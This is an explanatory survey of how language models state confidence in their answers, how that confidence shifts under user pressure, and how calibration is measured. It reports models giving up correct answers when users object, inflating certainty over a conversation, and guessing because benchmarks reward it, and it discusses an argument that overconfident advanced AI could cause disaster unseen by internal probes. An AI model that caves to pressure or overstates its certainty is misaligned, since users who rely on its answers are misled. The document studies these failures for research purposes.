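# Overconfidence under pressure in language models, and asking for confidence separately from answers

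## What stated confidence is, and what it means to press a model for it

Stated confidence is the certainty a language model reports in its own answer, either in words ("fairly sure") or as a number ("85%"). Researchers often call it verbalized confidence. Anyone can get it by asking the model, without access to the model's internals. Its usefulness depends on calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy.

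A model's stated confidence can also change during a conversation without any new facts, when a user repeats the question, objects, or seeks reassurance. Some researchers find that stated confidence rises under this pressure. Others find that models abandon correct answers, and still others regard stated confidence as a separate behaviour, only loosely related to correctness. They disagree partly because "confidence" refers to several different measurements, and partly because the follow-up messages vary considerably between experiments.

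### How an answer comes about

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, point out that this objective rewards good prediction and involves no check of whether the text is true. When a user asks how sure the model is, it generates a figure such as "90%" the same way it generates other text, from tokens that have a high probability after that question and the answer before it.

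Pretraining alone yields a program that continues text, so developers train it further on human preferences. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method in two steps. First, annotators mark which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives answers a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. No step checks whether the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, unless developers add one, and some researchers think this is a cause of overconfidence.

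Ordinary tests also do little to reward models for admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so developers who optimise for such benchmarks end up with models that guess. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

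### Four signals of confidence

The practice of asking models for confidence in words goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They recorded how often GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was right on each type of arithmetic problem. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with the success rate for that type of problem, so that it learned to state low confidence on the types it usually got wrong. The training covered only addition and subtraction. On new questions with several right answers each, such as naming a prime below 208, the stated figures had a mean squared error of 22.0, against 37.4 for the raw probability of the answer (lower is better). On multiplication and division, the stated figures did worse than the raw probability, with an error of 15.5 against 10.4.

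That raw probability is the basis of a second signal, sequence likelihood. A researcher computes it from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, without asking the model for its confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, uses the exponential of the average log-probability, which is the same as the geometric mean. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.71. The score measures how likely the wording is, so a false claim can score high. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where every word follows naturally but the claim is false. Lin and colleagues note that a true claim can also score low, because if there are many ways to phrase it, each phrasing may get a low probability.

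P(True) avoids some of this by having the model judge whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models answer a question, then showed them the question again with the proposed answer and two options, (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "true" option. Unlike stated confidence, this number never appears in the model's text; a researcher reads it from the token probabilities. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model (52 billion parameters) could separate its right answers from its wrong ones with fairly good calibration. Without examples, its P(True) tended to be near 50%. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before any answer existed, whether they would get a question right. The predictions were accurate on trivia but carried over only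 partly to arithmetic and code.

The last of the four is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Tran averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of an answer and fitted a logistic regression to predict from them whether the first answer is right. Tran then kept the probe fixed as the conversation continued. A probe requires access to the model's internals, and it may rely on a feature that only happens to correlate with right answers in the training questions.

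These signals can differ widely on the same questions. On a hard exam with ten options per question, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence in their token probabilities. The models answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, so these figures apply to weak models on difficult material.

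Stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than probabilities estimated from a model's samples. Kadavath and colleagues found that the token probabilities of a preference-trained version of their model looked badly calibrated, although a single rescaling largely fixed this. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore tried asking preference-trained models to state their confidence as a number. For the model behind ChatGPT on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.144 when they estimated its probabilities from ten repeated samples and 0.071 when they asked for its confidence. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the error to 0.047. On questions that play on common misconceptions, the error with the four-guess prompt was still 0.199.

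Xiong and colleagues tested five models on a wider range of tasks in the same year and got less encouraging results. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was much lower. More capable models did better, but even they had trouble stating higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

In tests from 2026, how well stated confidence matched accuracy depended heavily on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested question answering by AI agents, finds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, finds that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident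 on all four question types and that two models scored better than the human tester. Overconfidence is still common, but we can no longer safely assume that an untested model is overconfident.

### Kinds of pressing

To press a model is to send it a follow-up about an answer it has already given. Tran separates two parts of such a message: what the user does (repeat, agree, object) and whether the message contains an answer of its own. Suppose a model has correctly answered that Scotland's Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and has put its confidence at 70%. The user might continue in any of these ways:

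| Kind of pressing | Sample message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | "Please answer again, briefly." | Nothing |
| Agreement | "Yes, that's correct. Please answer again." | The user's approval |
| Request for reassurance | "This goes to print tonight. Tell me it's right." | A wish for a particular reply |
| Empty challenge | "I think that's wrong." | Doubt, with no alternative |
| Counter-answer | "I think it was 1881." | Another answer, here a false one |
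| Opponent's argument | "Trains crossed it until 1881, so it can't have fallen in 1879." | A reason, here a false one |

Taken literally, "Are you sure?" is a request for reassurance, but people often say it when they suspect a mistake. Saadat and Nemzer treat it as an expression of uncertainty and contrast it with the blunter "You are wrong!"

After any of these messages, the model may keep or change its answer and its confidence figure, so there are four possible outcomes. It may keep both 1879 and 70%. It may keep 1879 but now report 90%, or 50%. It may switch to 1881 and still report 70%, or change both the answer and the figure. Switching answers with little change in confidence happens on a large scale. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, reports an adjusted capitulation rate of about 61 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna in one condition, while the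 model's average confidence rose by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. No model's average moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. Whether GPT-5.6 Luna looks stable or easily swayed therefore depends on whether a researcher records its confidence or its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found a different pattern with persuasive arguments over several rounds. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had already been falling round by round.

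A model that changes its answer after a follow-up may be giving up a correct one, such as 1879, or correcting a mistake, so careful experiments also record whether each answer was right.

### How far the figure should move

Bayes' rule gives a yardstick for the confidence figure. In odds form it reads

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 70% corresponds to 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the new observation is if the answer is right with how probable it is if the answer is wrong. A user who merely repeats the question is equally likely to do so in both cases, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 2.33, so the stated confidence should stay at 70%, even after ten repetitions.

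Raising confidence from 70% to 90% means raising the odds from about 2.33 to 9, which takes evidence about 3.9 times as likely to appear if the answer is right as if it is wrong. Confirmation from a reference work that confirms 90% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones would be about that strong. A model that makes the same change because someone asked twice has behaved as though it had looked the answer up in such a work and found it confirmed.

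The ratio for an empty challenge need not be 1. If users say "I think that's wrong" after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the ratio is one third, the odds drop to 0.78 and the confidence should fall to about 44%. It is therefore reasonable for a model to lower its confidence somewhat if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, but not if they object at random. The model usually cannot tell which kind of user it has.

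The same arithmetic shows the problem with switching answers while keeping the same confidence. A model that gives 70% to 1879 has at most 30% left for 1881, or odds of at most 0.43. If it then gives 70% to 1881, it has treated the user's message as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 5.4. That could be right if the user is a railway historian, but it is too much weight to give a stranger who says only "I think it was 1881".

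If a model is asked a question again, repeats its calculation and gets the same result, some extra confidence may be justified. That justification comes from the second calculation, but a short question about a date leaves little to calculate.

### Why the figure matters

People rely more on an AI's answer when it sounds more certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the rate at which people relied on an answer ranged from 4% when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% with "I am certain it's". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, although the difference was only about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence followed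 the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

A fluent answer can have this effect even without a stated confidence figure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later one, advice from an AI that expressed no doubt raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying for right answers and fining wrong ones improved accuracy somewhat,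 but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it. The sizes of these effects depend on the researchers' choice of questions that the AI got wrong.

People disagree about what a chatbot's displayed confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, which would leave a user no reason to check it. Several switched between readings within one interview.

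Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, usually with an indicator of confidence or sources. Participants rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, slightly above the 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence indicator. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, though trust did fall further after a confident error, which is a reason to prefer cautious confidence figures. Each participant saw only one screenshot and had nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how months of confident answers affect a regular user.

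Showing an AI's uncertainty does not always lower people's trust in it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty displayed for each relation had more confidence in the AI than the baseline group did (3.52 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and less confidence in themselves (4.09 against 4.28).

Overconfidence could be more dangerous in AI systems that act on their own estimates. The AI safety researcher Tim Hua argues that overconfidence in early transformative AI, the first systems powerful enough to reshape society, is a neglected and possibly existential problem. People may use these systems to design new institutions, dangerous technologies or a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. If the systems are overconfident about what is safe, they could cause a disaster without any ill intent. Tools that search a model's internals for hidden motives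 might find nothing, because the system would not have detected its own error. Hua also doubts that training on forecasting questions would fix this, since a model that forecasts well may still misjudge its own work.

The main objection is that an agent capable of all this would notice its own overconfidence. General overconfidence shows up wherever there is feedback, and it is easily corrected by lowering every estimate. Building a superintelligence requires learning from many subtler mistakes, so it would be strange for this one to survive. Hua's defenders answer that correction needs outcomes to learn from, which are scarce or hard to obtain in some of the domains that matter most. They add that the first dangerous systems may learn from experience less efficiently than people do. Much of the dispute is about whether the overconfidence is general or confined to areas with little feedback.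 The objection is strong if it is general, but even the critics expect poor predictions where there is little feedback.

Research mathematics is an area of the second kind. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then give each a probability of success. The probabilities were far too high, although the model had more often than not given higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve than to those it didn't. The objection is right that someone who had the results could correct much of the error by scaling the probabilities down. But the model chose its problems before there were any results, and a system deciding whether it can safely build its successor would be in the same position.

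## How the calibration of reported confidence is measured

Confidence figures can be too high or too low overall and still help to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, as with ChatGPT's probabilities for the open conjectures. Researchers measure the overall level and the ranking separately because pressing a model may change the level but not the ranking.

A model might answer ten questions, report 90% confidence in each answer and get seven right. If a user then asks all ten again, the model might repeat the same answers but report 97% confidence, even though it has no new evidence and still gets seven right.

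### Level and ranking

The most direct measure of level is the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, call it overconfidence and define it as

gap = average confidence − accuracy.

In the example the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and re-asking raises it to 0.27. A negative gap means underconfidence. The measure's weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on half its answers and gets 80% of them right, then reports 95% on the other half and gets 75% right. Its gap is zero, even though its reported confidence was off by 20 points on each half.

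Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and taking the gap within each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. The model whose errors cancelled has an ECE of 0.20. In the ten-answer example, all the answers at a given turn fall in the same bin, so the ECE equals the gap, which is 0.20 and then 0.27.

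A reliability diagram plots the same comparison. Each bin becomes a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Re-asking moves the example's single point right, from (0.90, 0.70) to (0.97, 0.70). If a model abandoned correct answers and kept reporting 90%, its point would move down. Both movements increase the ECE, so the ECE alone can't distinguish them.

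The Brier score works on single answers and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c_i − y_i)²,

where c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. At 97% the right answers contribute almost nothing, but each wrong one contributes 0.94, and the score rises to about 0.283. Reporting 50% for every answer always gives 0.25, whatever the accuracy. By this measure, then, the model's original 90% was no better than reporting 50% throughout, and the 97% was worse.

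Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, since none of these numbers measures it directly. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. When all ten answers have the same confidence, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 both before and after re-asking.

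A second model is also right on seven of ten answers, but its reported confidence varies. It reports 90% on seven answers, six of them right, and 40% on three, one of them right. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 4) / 21, or 0.76.

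| Confidence reported on ten answers, seven right | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 97% on all, after re-asking | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.283 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 90% on seven, 40% on three | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.76 |

If re-asking raised the second model's figures from 90% to 97% and from 40% to 60%, its gap would triple to 0.16 while its AUROC stayed at 0.76. The figures would be just as useful for deciding which answers to check first, but anyone who read 97% as the chance of being right would be misled more than before.

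### Why a perfect ECE can be worthless

A model that reports 70% confidence in each of ten answers and gets seven right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence figures don't help a user find the three wrong answers. A developer could get an ECE of zero on any test by replacing every confidence figure with the model's average accuracy on that test.

The Brier score discourages this because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. To see why, let p be the probability that an answer is right and c the confidence reported. The expected squared error is

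p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = p, so exaggerating or understating confidence can only make the expected score worse. If the model has any information that separates its better answers from its worse ones, it also scores better by using it than by reporting its average accuracy for every answer, which is not true of ECE.

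Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show the difference in a simulation. They simulated 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly between 0 and 1, and drew ten answers to each. A method that always reported the average accuracy, 50%, had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A method that based its confidence only on each question's true difficulty, not on the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

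The method achieves those last figures even though it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question identical confidence. A model whose stated confidence worked this way would report 70% confidence that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, and still report 70% after switching its answer to 1881. Xia and colleagues therefore propose checking, without an answer key, whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of the prompt or answer changes, and whether it changes when the answer's meaning does.

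The Brier score includes the term p(1 − p), which depends on how uncertain the answers are, so even an honest, well-informed forecaster scores worse on some question sets than on others. In the ten-answer example this term is 0.21, and miscalibration adds 0.04 before re-asking and 0.073 after it. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare, which is one reason researchers usually publish ECE and AUROC beside them.

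### Following confidence through a conversation

When a model reports its confidence at every turn of a conversation, pooling the reports can hide a change between turns. Suppose a model always reports 90%, gets every answer right before a challenge and gets 80% right after it. Its pooled accuracy is 90% and its pooled ECE is zero, although its ECE at each turn is 0.10. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore use ECE@T, which is the ordinary ECE computed only on answers from turn T. In the ten-answer example, ECE@1 is 0.20 and ECE@2 is 0.27.

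Other conversations do bring new information, and there confidence ought to rise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, use guessing games in which each turn adds a clue. Because the games differ in length, they assign turn i of a game with L turns the information level i / L, so turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 both count as halfway. They divide the levels into B groups and compute

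InfoECE = (1/B) Σ |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

A low InfoECE means that average confidence stays close to average accuracy as clues accumulate. But within a level, overconfidence on some guesses can cancel underconfidence on others, as it does in the signed gap.

Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how consistently confidence rises during a game. It is the number of pairs of turns in which the later confidence is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For confidence of 40%, 60%, 55% and 80%, five pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that added one point per turn, whatever the user wrote, would get the maximum score of 1. The experiment therefore includes a placebo that replaces the clue with an empty exchange, which asks whether this is a valid hint and answers yes. If confidence rises as much after the placebo as after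 a clue, the rise reflects the length of the conversation.

When the user adds nothing, a model's confidence should not change. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, measures change with a drift score, which is confidence at turn five minus confidence at turn one. The same subtraction on the ten-answer example gives +0.07. Because a drift score is calculated without an answer key, it cannot show whether either confidence figure was right.

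Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence without an answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ask two debating models for their chances of winning. Only one can win, so the two estimates should sum to 100%. If one model reports 80% and the other 75%, the sum is 155%, so at least one estimate is too high, whoever wins.

In this design, each debater reports its confidence that it will win before it sees the opponent's speech from the same round, so two calibrated debaters with different information could both report more than 50% in a single debate. Over many debates, however, the two figures must still sum to about 100% on average, so checking their sum is sound for averages but weaker for individual debates.

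### Traps in the numbers

Ten answers are too few to establish that a model is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated model that reports 90% confidence in each answer would still get seven or fewer of ten right about 7% of the time. Small samples also inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute differences and chance errors therefore can't cancel between bins. For the same model, ECE would average about 0.07 over many ten-answer tests, although its true value is zero.

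AUROC is less reliable when a model gives few wrong answers, which can happen even in a large test. In the study by Michael and colleagues, three models each got 83 of 86 law-school logic questions right. An AUROC for any of those models would compare the 83 right answers with only three wrong ones, and changing the confidence in one wrong answer could move the score by up to 0.33.

Drift in reported confidence is hard to detect when the starting figure is near 100%. A model that reports 98% can rise by only two points, even though going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49:1 to 99:1. In Harshavardhan's experiment, the models reported about 98% to 100% on factual and technical questions from the start. The near-zero drift on those questions is therefore weak evidence that re-asking wouldn't change a figure of 70%.

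That experiment also used only 15 questions per model in the conversation condition, and a third of them were open-ended, with no single correct answer. Confidence in an answer to such a question can't be checked against an outcome, so its calibration error has no clear meaning.

In a control condition, Harshavardhan put the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro five times, each in a fresh conversation. The expected calibration error fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second, while the model's confidence hardly changed. Noise or inconsistent scoring is a more likely explanation than Harshavardhan's interpretation, a natural improvement in calibration, because the model carried nothing over from one conversation to the next.

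Researchers also have to choose their bins, and two common choices are bins of equal width, such as 80% to 90%, and bins that each hold the same number of answers. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the answers have 91% confidence and are all correct, and the other half have 99% confidence and are 90% correct, a single bin from 90% to 100% shows 95% confidence, 95% accuracy and no error. Separate bins show an error of 0.09. The edges matter too, because models often report round numbers, and a figure of exactly 90% may go into the bin below or above. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which separates claims of complete certainty from the rest.

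Grading errors affect every measure except drift. If the grader rejects one right answer in the ten-answer example because of its wording, accuracy falls to 60% and the gap rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Most large studies now use a language model as the grader. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that smaller models often misjudged answers and tended not to mark a response as "not attempted" even when it contained no valid answer.

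Which responses and questions researchers exclude also matters. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. This was a small number among thousands, but it removed cases where a model expressed doubt. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86.

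The most important pitfall in measuring the effect of pressure is that overconfidence can rise only because accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers seven of ten questions correctly and reports 90% confidence in each answer. The user then suggests wrong answers, and the model gives up two of its correct ones but still reports 90% on all ten. The gap between average confidence and accuracy doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, and the Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.41, although the model is no more confident than before. Reporting that pressure makes models "more overconfident" would be correct by definition but would mislead most readers. To avoid this, a study needs to publish accuracy and average confidence for each turn, along with the calibration error.

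### LifeEval and the hard–easy effect

Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are, but difficulty is awkward to vary on its own because harder questions usually differ in subject or format too. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid this problem. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, asks for a guess at the age of death, and then asks how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model might guess that a 25-year-old American man will die at 78, and put its chance of being within five years at 35%.

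US government life tables give the actual chance. For each age inside the range, the researchers multiply the probability of surviving to that age by the probability of dying at it, and add up the products. If the guess is k, the allowed distance r and the age already reached a, then

chance of success = Σ S_i × q_i, for i from k − r to k + r,

where S_i is the chance that someone who has reached a survives to age i, and q_i is the chance that a person aged i dies at that age. The calculation compares each stated confidence with a probability instead of a single hit or miss, which removes much of the sampling noise. It also gives an exact measure of difficulty: one minus the chance of success for the best possible guess.

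Michael and colleagues registered their plan before the study and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on LifeEval and five existing question sets. The existing sets covered true-or-false trivia, science, law-school logic, reading comprehension and the detection of false answers. The main departure they list from their plan concerns LifeEval, for which they had planned to count each guess as either inside or outside the right range.

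Across all the question sets, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely. On the logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B reported 89% confidence and got 34% right, and GPT-4o reported 86% and got 36% right. On reading comprehension, OpenAI's o3 reported 76% and got 98% right. Almost every model was underconfident on the science and reading questions, where accuracy was highest.

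LifeEval shows the same pattern with a single kind of question. When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they reported 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect.

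If confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does, it will be too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high, so the effect need not come from boastfulness. Michael and colleagues measured how much confidence responds by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. A slope of zero means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope near one means that confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it reported about the same confidence whether its answer had to be correct to within one year or twenty. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models' average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

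Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. The researchers used another model to check for this, and it found strong evidence in 71% of responses from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% from o3. Excluding the responses with such evidence raised o3's slope from 0.19 to 0.41, though only 36 responses were left. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with almost no sign of memorised tables, provides better evidence, with a slope of 0.18 and an ECE of 0.040. Reasoning models therefore probably adjust better to difficulty, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

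Chhikara found a similar contrast in GPT-4o on factual questions. Its ECE was 0.45 on a hard set, where it got 35% right, and 0.07 on an easy one, where it got 90% right. Showing it four options for each hard question, one of them correct, raised its accuracy to 73% and cut the ECE to 0.037. On the easy set, the same change raised the ECE slightly, to 0.083. A model's measured calibration therefore depends on the test and its format.

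Because of the hard–easy effect, o3's calibration would improve if re-asking raised its confidence on the reading questions from 76% to 86% without changing its answers. That increase would be no better justified than a similar one on hard questions, which would make calibration worse. To find out whether pressure inflates confidence, researchers therefore need to measure the change in reported confidence and assess calibration separately.

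### Calibration and guessing in late 2026

The most widely cited calibration figures for leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions that Scale Labs built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks the answer against the key. Scale then computes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in expected calibration error (ECE).

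In late 2026, the most accurate model on Scale's leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The second most accurate answered 46.5% correctly and had the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, 20 points. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results for several developers' models as of May 2026. The last column below shows the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it reported 100% confidence on every question, which is roughly its share of wrong answers.

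| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if it always reported 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration was only three points better than that of a model that always reports 100% confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly less accurate but much better calibrated. When Scale first published the test, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80. Part of the fall since then is automatic, because a model that always reports 100% becomes better calibrated with every additional right answer. But some models have also changed how they report confidence. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already found much lower errors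 in those two reasoning models than in their predecessors.

These numbers probably overstate how overconfident the same models are in everyday use. The organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models had failed it or, if it was multiple choice, had done no better than chance. This made the test hard, and the hard–easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard tests. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate measured overconfidence, because a confident right answer can be marked wrong. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a cleaned-up version with some harder questions, partly to prepare for when models reach the highest score that such mistakes allow.

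Some tests measure how often a model guesses, rather than how well its reported confidence matches its accuracy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy counts only right answers, so that ranking does not show how often the model guesses when it does not know.

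The hallucination rate does not take reported confidence into account. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, even if it attaches a perfectly calibrated 20% confidence to each guess. A model that declines most of the questions it does not know the answer to has a low rate, even if it reports 99% confidence in its mistakes. The model in the ten-answer example declined nothing and got three answers wrong, so its rate is 100% whether it reports 90% confidence or 97%.

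## The case that conversation and training inflate certainty

In the ten-answer example, the model raised its confidence from 90% to 97% when asked again, although it had learned nothing new. Some researchers think real conversations often have this effect. In the strongest form of their view, preference training gives a model high confidence figures from the start, because reward models score hedged answers lower. Conversation then pushes the figures up further, because each reply defending the answer becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. Neither process depends on whether the answer is right, so confidence should rise on wrong answers too, even when someone presents good arguments against them.

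If average confidence rises steadily during conversations, the figures must be wrong at the start, at the end, or both, and we can tell this without knowing the right answers. A calibrated model's confidence can go up or down in any one conversation, but over many conversations the changes should average zero. If its confidence could be predicted to rise from 73% to 83% over the next two replies, it should already be 83%.

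### Ten models in debate

The main evidence for a rise of this kind comes from debates that Prasad and Nguyen staged between ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They adapted six policy motions from a school debating championship and gave each side an explicit burden of proof. Each model made three speeches. It wrote its opening without seeing its opponent's. In the rebuttal it had to quote one of the opponent's claims before answering it, and in the final speech it had to weigh the two cases against each other.

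After each of its speeches, a model placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and explained the bet in a private note. By the second bet it had read the opponent's opening, and by the third it had read the rebuttal as well. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Final bet | Debates with both final bets at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
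| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, each shown the other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

If the debaters were calibrated, their average bet would be 50% in every cell of the first three columns. In debates between different models, the average bet started 23 points too high and ended 33 points too high. By then the models had read two speeches against their case, which should have lowered bets that started so high.

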